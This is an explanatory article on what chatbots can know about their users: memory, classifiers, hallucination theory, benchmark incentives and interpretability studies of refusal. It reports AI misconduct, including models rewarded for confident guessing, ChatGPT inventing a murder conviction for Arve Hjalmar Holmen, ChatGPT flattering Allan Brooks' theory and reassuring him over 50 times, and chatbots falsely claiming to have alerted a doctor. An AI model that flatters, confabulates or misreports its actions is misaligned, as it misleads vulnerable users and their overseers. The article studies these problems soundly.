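# Hallucination and knowledge in language models: can a chatbot know its user's situation or state?

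## The question, and where a chatbot's information about its user comes from

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. People tell these programs about their work, health and troubles. When something goes wrong, people often say the chatbot "knew" that a user was in distress, was a child or was planning an attack. Relatives say so after a death, and lawyers now argue it in court.

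A claim that a chatbot knows its user's situation or state is hard to judge. A kind and fitting reply is weak evidence that it was based on information about the user, because language models can also produce plausible statements that have no basis, which researchers call hallucination. It is also often unclear who or what is supposed to have the knowledge.

### Three candidates for the knower

In the sentence "ChatGPT knew she was in distress," "ChatGPT" can mean the language model, the network that generated the reply. It can also mean the whole product, which includes stored notes about the user and a monitoring classifier, separate software that scores messages for risks such as self-harm. Or it can mean the company, meaning its staff and the records they can open.

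The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has made two of these claims against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), their suit alleges that the company's systems detected how severe his conversations were and did not end them, which is a claim about the product. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI knew certain features, including memory and imitated empathy, would endanger vulnerable users. This is a claim about what the company knew of vulnerable users in general, not of Adam in particular.

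One candidate can have information that another lacks. Monitoring software may flag a message that the model answers as if nothing were wrong. The model may respond with alarm in a conversation that no employee opens, as must be true of most conversations at the scale of these services. Staff may learn that a user is in danger from her mother's email when no software detected anything. Anthropic, for example, has internal procedures for warnings that come from user reports or third-party referrals rather than from its automated detection.

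### How a language model produces a reply

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of the machinery. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights, over millions or billions of examples, until the network does its task well. For a language model the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

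P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the network might give "be" the highest probability. The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It builds the whole reply this way, one token at a time.

Companies train a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. It can then continue any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on replies that people have ranked, to make helpful and harmless answers more likely. The model can acquire a sympathetic manner from posttraining alone, and will then use it with nearly everybody.

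The weights normally stay fixed while people use the product, and they are the same for every user. Information about a particular user therefore has to come from the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it computes a reply, including the conversation so far. As the context passes through the layers, each unit computes a number called an activation. Unlike the weights, activations change with every text. A mechanism called attention lets the activations for one word take up information from other words, so in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the network can link "it" to "class". Attention can also give "I'm fine" a different effect after a page of despair than it has alone.

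If a network represents the fact that its user is frightened, or fourteen, that representation is in the activations and is called a user model. Researchers look for one by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also alter the activations, for example by pushing them along a chosen direction (called steering), and observe how the output changes. In one such causal experiment, on grammar, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

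Knowing that a model was trained to predict tokens isn't enough to tell whether it tracks anything about the person typing. Researchers can find that out only by studying trained models. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them.

### From model to product

A language model does not converse on its own. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) insisted on distinguishing the bare model from the system around it. That system needs an inner loop, which draws one token after another until the reply is complete, and an outer loop, which alternates replies with the user's turns. In the simple design he described, the software also placed hidden text before the user's question. This text introduced a conversation between a human and a clever AI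 agent, so that the most likely continuation was an answer. He argued that a simple system like this knows nothing about the person it serves, including whether that person exists.

Shanahan (2024) later clarified his view in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He allowed that it is natural to remark to a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", because the phrase helps make sense of the conversation that follows. He also thought that such words need less caution as designers add images, web access and other ways to find things out. Current products have several of these.

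They may also use more than one model in a single conversation. ChatGPT has a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that, according to an OpenAI executive, it works message by message. Two consecutive replies can therefore come from different models.

For this sort of reason, some philosophers doubt that the user talks to any single thing. Jonathan Birch, quoted in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), argues that every step of a chat is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and that only the textual record persists throughout. He concludes that the persisting companion is an illusion. Keeling and Street, by contrast, defend as plausible the view that a character with its own mind may emerge in the exchange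 between user and model, even when several models contribute to it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise holds that users deal with a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread. If so, the character is another candidate for what knows about the user. But it has no new source of information, because anything that carries over from one reply to the next must still do so through the record of the conversation.

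### The channels

A chatbot's information about its user comes mostly from what the user writes, including what she states outright and what her spelling, choice of language or questions reveal. The conversation also contains the chatbot's own replies, which can mislead it. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a test in which a model has to continue a conversation that has already gone wrong. The company explains that models find it hard to change direction because they process the earlier dialogue as their own and tend to stay consistent with it. A chatbot that guesses wrongly about the user in one reply can therefore treat the guess as established fact ten replies later.

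Users can also send images and files, and let the product draw on other sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes. The Claude Opus 4.7 instructions in Anthropic's *System Prompts* tell the model to search for a suitable tool before it concludes that it has no access to a person's location, calendar or files.

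Account data provide less information. ChatGPT may use the name on a user's account if she lets it refer to her chat history. Anthropic requires users to affirm that they are 18 or over, but this doesn't prove their age. Futurism reported that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT to detect users under 18 and move them to a more restricted version.

The company instructs the model through the system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation, and that the published version covers only some chats with web search turned off. The September 1 text in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) supplies the current date but no facts about the individual user. It warns that Claude's understanding of a situation depends on what the user writes, which Claude cannot verify. For the same reason,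 the company forbids the model to address anyone by a name inferred from an email address or a username.

Saved memory is a set of notes about a user that the product stores between conversations and inserts into later contexts. When OpenAI launched it in April 2024, the model wrote notes mainly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, the company added a background process that compiles notes from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the feature around that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that the older notes tend to become outdated and incorrect. It gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore and still gets Singapore restaurants after flying home.

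Two studies have examined such notes in data that ChatGPT users donated. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 entries from 80 users. Only 4 percent followed an explicit request, but the researchers searched for words like "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased differently. They classed 52 percent as psychological, such as a note that a user fears failure in career decisions, and judged 84 percent to be directly grounded in what the user had said. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95 percent of entries arose without a request. They also found that the process turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits, so a user who mentions a bad week may end up with a note that she has depression. Even a note that accurately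 reflects the conversation can be wrong about the user if her life has since changed or somebody else was typing. Since August 2026, Claude's memory has left out topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", a separate kind of short note that records earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT may use them in later chats when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations, so some contain errors. According to OpenAI's help page, switching off Memory does not disable this kind of safety use.

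The last source is training, which gives the model many general patterns about people, such as what those who write about exams and a strict mother tend to be like, or how people who aren't sleeping tend to feel. These patterns can help it guess well about a user who fits them, but they contain nothing about her individually unless her own writing was in the training text.

### What the model normally cannot observe

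In Shanahan's example, a person asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple text chatbot cannot. Nor can it check on its user. In a typed chat, the model cannot see her face or ask her friend or doctor about her. After she logs off, nothing she does reaches the context unless she comes back and writes about it or a connected source records it. The context doesn't even show how long she was silent unless the product inserts the time.

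The model also normally gets no signal that a monitoring classifier has fired. Anthropic describes its self-harm classifier as a small AI model, separate from the one that writes the replies, that scans active conversations. When it detects a possible risk, a banner with helplines appears on the user's screen. Some alerts reach the model. The Anthropic prompt mentions reminders that the company may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. It lists six, on topics such as images, cybersecurity and very long conversations, and none of their names refers to self-harm. So a product can contain a clear record of a user's distress while the model writing the reply has only the user's messages to go on.

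### Five cases

Five invented cases show how differently a fact about a user and a chatbot's reply can be connected.

- Case A: A user writes that she is desperate and cannot cope. She means it.
- Case B: A user writes that she has not slept for three days, that she has given her dog away, and that she wants help with a letter to her sister. She is desperate, but she does not say so.
- Case C: A novelist types exactly the words of case B, to try out a scene. She does not mention the novel, and she is in good spirits.
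- Case D: A user asks for help with her timetable, and the chatbot replies "you are carrying a lot", as it does to almost everyone. She is in fact carrying a lot.
- Case E: Saved memory contains a note that the user is depressed, and the chatbot replies accordingly. The note dates from a time when her brother used the account, and it was about him. She happens to be depressed too.

If the rest of the context is also the same, the model computes the same probabilities for B and C, and a classifier that scores the text gives them the same score, because they differ only in the life of the person typing. A saved note that the user writes fiction could distinguish them. Anthropic's classifier flags both real and fictional scenarios about suicide, which is reasonable because its only effect is to display a helpline.

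Someone can believe that the novelist is desperate, but nobody can know it, because she isn't, and only what is true can be known. "Detected" and "recognised" also imply truth, while "suspected" and "flagged" leave the facts open. Someone who alleges that a system detected a crisis is therefore alleging that the crisis was real, not only that the system gave a high score. Knowledge also requires more than truth, as D and E show. In both cases what the chatbot conveys about the user is true, but it would still be odd to say that the chatbot knew it.

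## Hallucination, confabulation and grounded output

In case D, the chatbot tells a user that she is carrying a lot, and she is. Researchers would disagree about whether this is a hallucination, because some use the word for false statements and others for statements with no basis. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so the reply is not one by that definition. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, which covers content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Under that definition, the reply is a hallucination if nothing the user wrote supports it.

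Broadly defined, a hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the model's context or training. Because the output must be presented as fact, the definition excludes fiction and guesses that the model labels as guesses.

### False, unfaithful and unsupported

An output is unfaithful if it does not match the context, and false if it does not match the world. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from her landlord that gives the wrong date for the end of her lease. A summary that repeats the date is false even though it is faithful to the letter, and correcting the date without saying so would make the summary true but unfaithful.

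Unfaithful output can contradict the context or go beyond it. The user in case B writes that she has not slept for three days. If the chatbot replies that a week without sleep is hard on anyone, it contradicts her. If it replies that money worries keep many people awake, and that hers will pass, it adds something she neither stated nor ruled out, though she may have money worries.

Researchers who study automatic summaries call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an addition the source doesn't support an extrinsic one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also uses these terms, but with slightly different meanings. There, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, as when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality. If a chatbot correctly guesses that a user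 has money worries, with no support in the conversation, the guess is therefore an extrinsic hallucination in the older usage but not a hallucination in the newer one. Anyone can find a contradiction by rereading the conversation, but checking an unsupported addition requires outside facts, and when these are private, often only the user has them.

### When grounded and true come apart

Output is grounded if its content depends, in the right way, on information the system has about the thing described. One can test for dependence by changing the information and checking whether the output changes. In case D, the chatbot would probably still have told the user that she was carrying a lot if she had asked for help with a holiday itinerary.

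The reply in case E depends on the saved note, because the chatbot would have answered differently without it. But the note was about the user's brother and contains no information about her, so the reply is ungrounded even though it is true. The words "in the right way" exclude such cases.

| | True of the user | False of the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | She writes that she cannot cope, and the chatbot responds to that (case A) | A saved note places her in Singapore, and she has since flown home |
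| **Not grounded** | The chatbot tells almost everyone that they are carrying a lot, and she is (case D) | The chatbot tells almost everyone that they are carrying a lot, and she is not |

Case C, the novelist, is harder to classify. The chatbot's response depends on what she typed, but her text describes a character. A worried reply is false either way, and it is grounded only if her words count as information about her.

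The gap between grounding and truth also appears in the mathematical study of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an influential framework, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contains no notion of truth. A "fact" in it is any statement that can occur in the kind of document the model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A true statement that Wikipedia lacks therefore counts as a hallucination, while a copied Wikipedia error does not. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues rule out copied errors by assuming that the training data contain none, so that a false statement cannot be grounded in the data. The assumption helps with proofs, but users misremember, exaggerate and lie about themselves, so a model's output can be grounded in what a user said and still be false.

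### Confabulation and bullshit

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. A text model has no senses, so several researchers prefer the term "confabulation". Doctors use that word when patients, typically with memory disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, fill gaps in memory with invented events they believe are real. In a language model, a confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap with plausible detail, without intent to deceive.

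Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" because a more precise metaphor would help both researchers and the public understand the technology. Their comparison draws on the anatomy of the brain. As *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* summarises it, weak monitoring by the right hemisphere lets the left hemisphere produce fluent stories that do not fit the context. A language model has no hemispheres, so this is an analogy and not evidence, but it suggests looking inside a model for a process that generates answers and a separate, weaker one that checks them.

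Machine-learning researchers often give "confabulation" a narrower meaning. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. In their example, a model given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training text contained a common misconception. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses the word for any confident wrong answer, consistent or not, so results about confabulation in one paper may not apply to another.

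The other rival term is "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it makes the right impression, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that the indifference comes from posttraining, because the people who rank replies tend to prefer complete and confident ones to hedged ones, and training therefore rewards the impression of reliability. In one of his examples, a chatbot without a clock says the time in Tokyo is 3:47 PM, and doesn't admit that it lacks this information until the user questions the answer.

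*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects all three words. "Hallucination" presupposes perception, it argues, while "confabulation" and "bullshit" presuppose an agent with some attitude to the truth, which a model is not. DeVilling has a reply to this, since he locates the indifference in the training process and needs no attitude in the model. He speaks of bullshit without a bullshitter. (Whether models have beliefs or anything like them is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

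A more serious problem is that DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in what training rewards. Kalai and colleagues cite several posttraining methods, including training on human ratings, that have reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories. Kazei notes that Meta's posttraining of Llama 3 included a stage that generates refusals for questions the model answers confidently but incorrectly. Some developers therefore train models in ways that make their output depend more on what is true.

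DeVilling's point about tone still holds despite this objection. He imagines a model that answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70 percent and gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence is perfectly accurate. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", a reader who trusts them all will be wrong 30 percent of the time without warning.

When a chatbot makes statements about its user, "confabulation" fits a specific invented detail, such as a reference to a sister the user never mentioned, while "bullshit" is closer to the stock sympathy of case D.

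### Why pretraining leads to invention

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give the most developed explanation of why models make things up. They begin with pretraining, proving that even if the training text contained no errors, a model that learned to imitate it well would still produce errors.

Their proof compares two tasks. One is to generate a valid statement. The other is to look at a given statement and classify it as valid or not. For the classification task, half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise count it as an error. The result is

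error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so the second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

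The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. It can accept an error, which means the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. It can also reject a valid statement because the model gives the statement too little probability. A calibrated model must place about as much probability below the threshold as the source does, and the valid statements there can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. A model that misclassifies 10 percent of the items will therefore generate errors about 20 percent of the time or more.

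By this argument, models tend to invent things where true statements are hard to tell from false ones. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, the error rate depends on how often each fact occurs in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing that the share of a sample consisting of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20 percent of the birthdays the model has to supply will be new to it, and it will get nearly all of them wrong. The full theorem subtracts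 small corrections, which come to about one percentage point, plus δ, when there are 364 wrong dates for each person and a billion training examples. The model makes few errors on facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday.

Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

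The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained, and it does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the program is badly calibrated, meaning its output does not match the distribution of its training text. Posttraining can also move a language model away from that distribution.

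A user's private circumstances are the extreme case of an arbitrary fact. What a user said to her sister last night is not in any training text, and no web search will find it, so the model can only guess unless the information is in its context.

A guessed birthday is right about one time in 365, but a guess that a student is tired before her exams is right much more often, because many students are. An invented statement about a user's private state can therefore easily be true, and if she confirms it, that is weak evidence that the model had any information about her. The next section covers how often chatbots make false statements of this kind.

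Kalai and colleagues also set aside a type of error that matters a great deal to users. They judge each response by the prompt and the response alone, so if someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error under their definition. They call the missing information latent context and leave it for future work. The desperate user in case B and the novelist in case C differ only in latent context.

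### Grading that rewards guessing

Posttraining could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but according to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to because of how developers grade their models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

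Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right. If errors cost nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. If an error costs 3 points, the guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and the model does better to decline. In general, with a penalty of L points for each error, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

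Penalising errors is an old idea, used in some school examinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess freely when a mistake is harmless and hold back when it is not. They argue that the main benchmarks should do this too, because a separate hallucination test has little influence as long as developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

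They illustrated the problem with a simple remedy in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and correct answers for all the models they tried, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how they would be graded, the remedy improved scores at every penalty level.

Developers can change the rewards in training as well as in testing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

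The incentive explanation is convincing for exam-like questions, where a grader has the right answer, but it needs some adjustment for conversation about the user's own life. The people who rate such replies usually don't know the user's circumstances either. They can judge only whether a reply seems apt and kind, so a penalty for errors has no effect on the errors they can't detect.

### How often current models hallucinate

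Language models have no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on the questions, on whether the model can search the web, and on how readily it declines to answer. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much declining matters. OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models, from which one can calculate what each would have scored per question if errors had carried a penalty.

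| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Average score, errors cost 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score, errors cost 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI also notes that some models come close to 100 percent accuracy on SimpleQA, which makes a rate from this one test a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

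Larger models also have this problem. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how each answer would be scored. With a penalty of 3 points or the equivalent for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at that penalty means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it chose to answer, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The four models date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the result is about a year behind what people now use.

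SimpleQA tests models on public facts, such as the years in which a politician held office. A good score does not show how a model behaves when a user asks, in effect, what is wrong with her.

### Features that mark a name as known

The statistical account explains what pushes models to guess. Other researchers have looked inside the network to see how it comes to answer or decline a given question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

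The researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and not the other, and found some that distinguished the groups across all four types, mostly in the middle layers. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

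Steering showed that these features affect the model's behavior. The researchers asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time, and it even declined to answer a question about a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from the network, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect overall, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

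Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any posttraining for conversation. They infer that posttraining linked the model's existing mechanism for recognising names to its tendency to decline to answer. They also warn that this mechanism may be specific to recalling facts and may not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge.

According to Kazei, later work confirmed the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and traced more of the steps. In that model, features that lead to a refusal are active by default in any conversation with a user. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model does not recognise the name, so it apologises and declines to answer. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When researchers switched on the known-answer features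 for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that somebody like him might have written, but he did not. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, enough to block the refusal. When researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. This account is incomplete, since the interventions had to be much stronger than natural activations, and some did not have the predicted effect.

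These experiments all concern named things, such as players and songs. A chatbot usually doesn't encounter its user as a name it either knows or doesn't know, and its reply rarely depends on recognising a name. A model might have a similar mechanism for detecting that nothing in the conversation shows how the user feels, but these experiments don't establish that.

An active feature for a concept, such as distress, does not prove that the concept was in the input. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed random noise to an image model and found features in its activations that matched recognisable concepts. When they scrambled the word order of ordinary text and gave it to a small language model, more features became active. In a third experiment, the features that a text activated helped to predict how unfaithful a model's summary of it would be.

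### Answering an unanswerable question

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model often answers a question even when it carries signs that it cannot. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions about a text that lacked the needed information. Just before the first token of the reply, they compared the scores of the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin a refusal. The difference, which they call the margin, agreed with what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

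In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for one Qwen model to 41 percent for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to typically about 5 percent of each network's components. Components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. This resembles the strong generator and weak monitor in the clinical analogy. The researchers conclude that such hallucinations are failures of control rather than knowledge.

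Their averages don't quite prove that, because a margin can separate the two kinds of question well overall while the model has no useful signal on the questions it gets wrong. A small classifier that they trained on the activations of these components provides better evidence. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the models' own margins. So at least some of the time, the models contained information that did not reach their output.

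Kazei's study, from November 2026, suggests that a refusal does not always reflect a model's awareness of its own ignorance. He tested three small models on 784 questions, some about well-known facts, some about obscure ones that were probably in the training text, and some about events after training had ended. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 30 percent correctly and 51 percent incorrectly, and declined the other 19 percent. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after training, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. It declined none of the obscure questions, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. The model seems to have been responding to a cue in the question, such as the date, and a user's remark about her own life may contain no such cue.

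Kazei also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to refuse or confabulate, and compared them with classifiers that saw only the text of the question and facts about its type. Without this comparison, which many earlier studies omitted, a probe may be detecting only the question's wording. His probes beat the best text-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the advantage could have been due to chance, though it was clear on other sets of questions.

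He then steered Qwen towards refusal. This could make every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the opening words, without touching the activations, worked just as well. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers correct. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not what the model can recall.

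He found no single feature for confabulation either. In Qwen, confabulation looks like the ordinary process of answering, but without the fact the answer needs. Claude 3.5 Haiku does nearly the reverse, declining by default, and differences in posttraining may explain the contrast. His results come from very small models, so they are weak evidence about what the strongest chatbots do. But they do show that a reply such as "I can't know how you feel" is not by itself evidence that the model has checked what information it has.

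### Detecting confabulation by asking again

If a confabulated answer is arbitrary, it should change when one asks again. Farquhar and colleagues use this for a method of detection called semantic entropy. They have the model answer the same question several times and sort the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then measure how widely the answers are spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different meanings, the entropy is

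H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If all ten answers give sotorasib's target as G12C, the entropy is 0. If five give G12C and five give G12D, the entropy is 1 bit, which suggests that the model is guessing.

The method needs no access to the activations and no list of right answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it misses errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception repeated in the training text. Other detectors use the activations directly. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one on a small set of features in a Gemma model, and it outperformed earlier methods on two standard sets of test questions.

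Semantic entropy works less well for statements about a user. In case D the chatbot may produce "you are carrying a lot" ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero even though nothing she wrote supports the reply. In case B the replies may vary because her message is open to several readings. Asking again only tests whether the model is consistent, so to find out whether a reply is grounded, one has to change what the user wrote and see whether the reply changes too.

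## False statements chatbots make about their users and about getting them help

A chatbot can be wrong about the person it addresses in at least five ways:

- It can invent biography, such as a job she never held or a crime she never committed.
- It can invent a memory, for example by referring to what she told it last week when she told it nothing.
- It can attach a true fact to the wrong person, as in case E, where the saved note was about the user's brother.
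- It can repeat an outdated fact, as when it recommends restaurants in Singapore to someone who has flown home.
- It can claim to have done something for her, such as alerting a doctor, that it has not done and may have no means of doing.

Outdated facts and facts attached to the wrong person come from a real record that doesn't fit the user. Invented biography, memories and actions have no record behind them, so they are confabulations. A single reply can mix any of these errors with accurate statements, so one has to check each claim separately.

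### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public profile. In August 2024, according to Silicon UK, he typed the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. He wanted to find out whether the chatbot had any information about him, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains. (noyb is an Austrian organisation that brings data protection cases, and it represents him.)

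ChatGPT replied that Holmen, who has never faced a criminal charge, was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder a third. It said the two boys, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that the case had shocked the nation.

Some of the details were true. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) confirms that Trondheim is his hometown and that he has three sons. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to a real one.

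noyb does not establish where these details came from. The training text may have contained some trace of him, or he may have revealed something in other prompts, since Silicon UK mentions that he entered several. ChatGPT may also have guessed. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and an easy guess for a Norwegian name. Three sons is a harder one, because only about one in eight families with three children has all boys. The combination suggests that the model had some information, but it is weak evidence. ChatGPT has answered questions about a great many people, and those whose invented biography happens to match their lives are the most likely to be alarmed and complain.

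So the hometown and the sons may have been based on real information about Holmen, but the murders were not. The true details made the false ones more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised the family would have had more reason to believe the rest. Holmen told noyb that this scared him most.

He complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the European legal requirement that personal data be accurate. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when asked about a person, and it no longer produced the murder story about him. The Irish regulator has since taken over as lead on the case, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026.

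### Allan Brooks and the reports that nobody received

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, says the conversation developed over about three weeks and 300 hours into a new theory of numbers, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics" and praised as revolutionary. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments and helped him write warnings to security agencies. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. These are allegations, but the complaint reproduces several of the messages.

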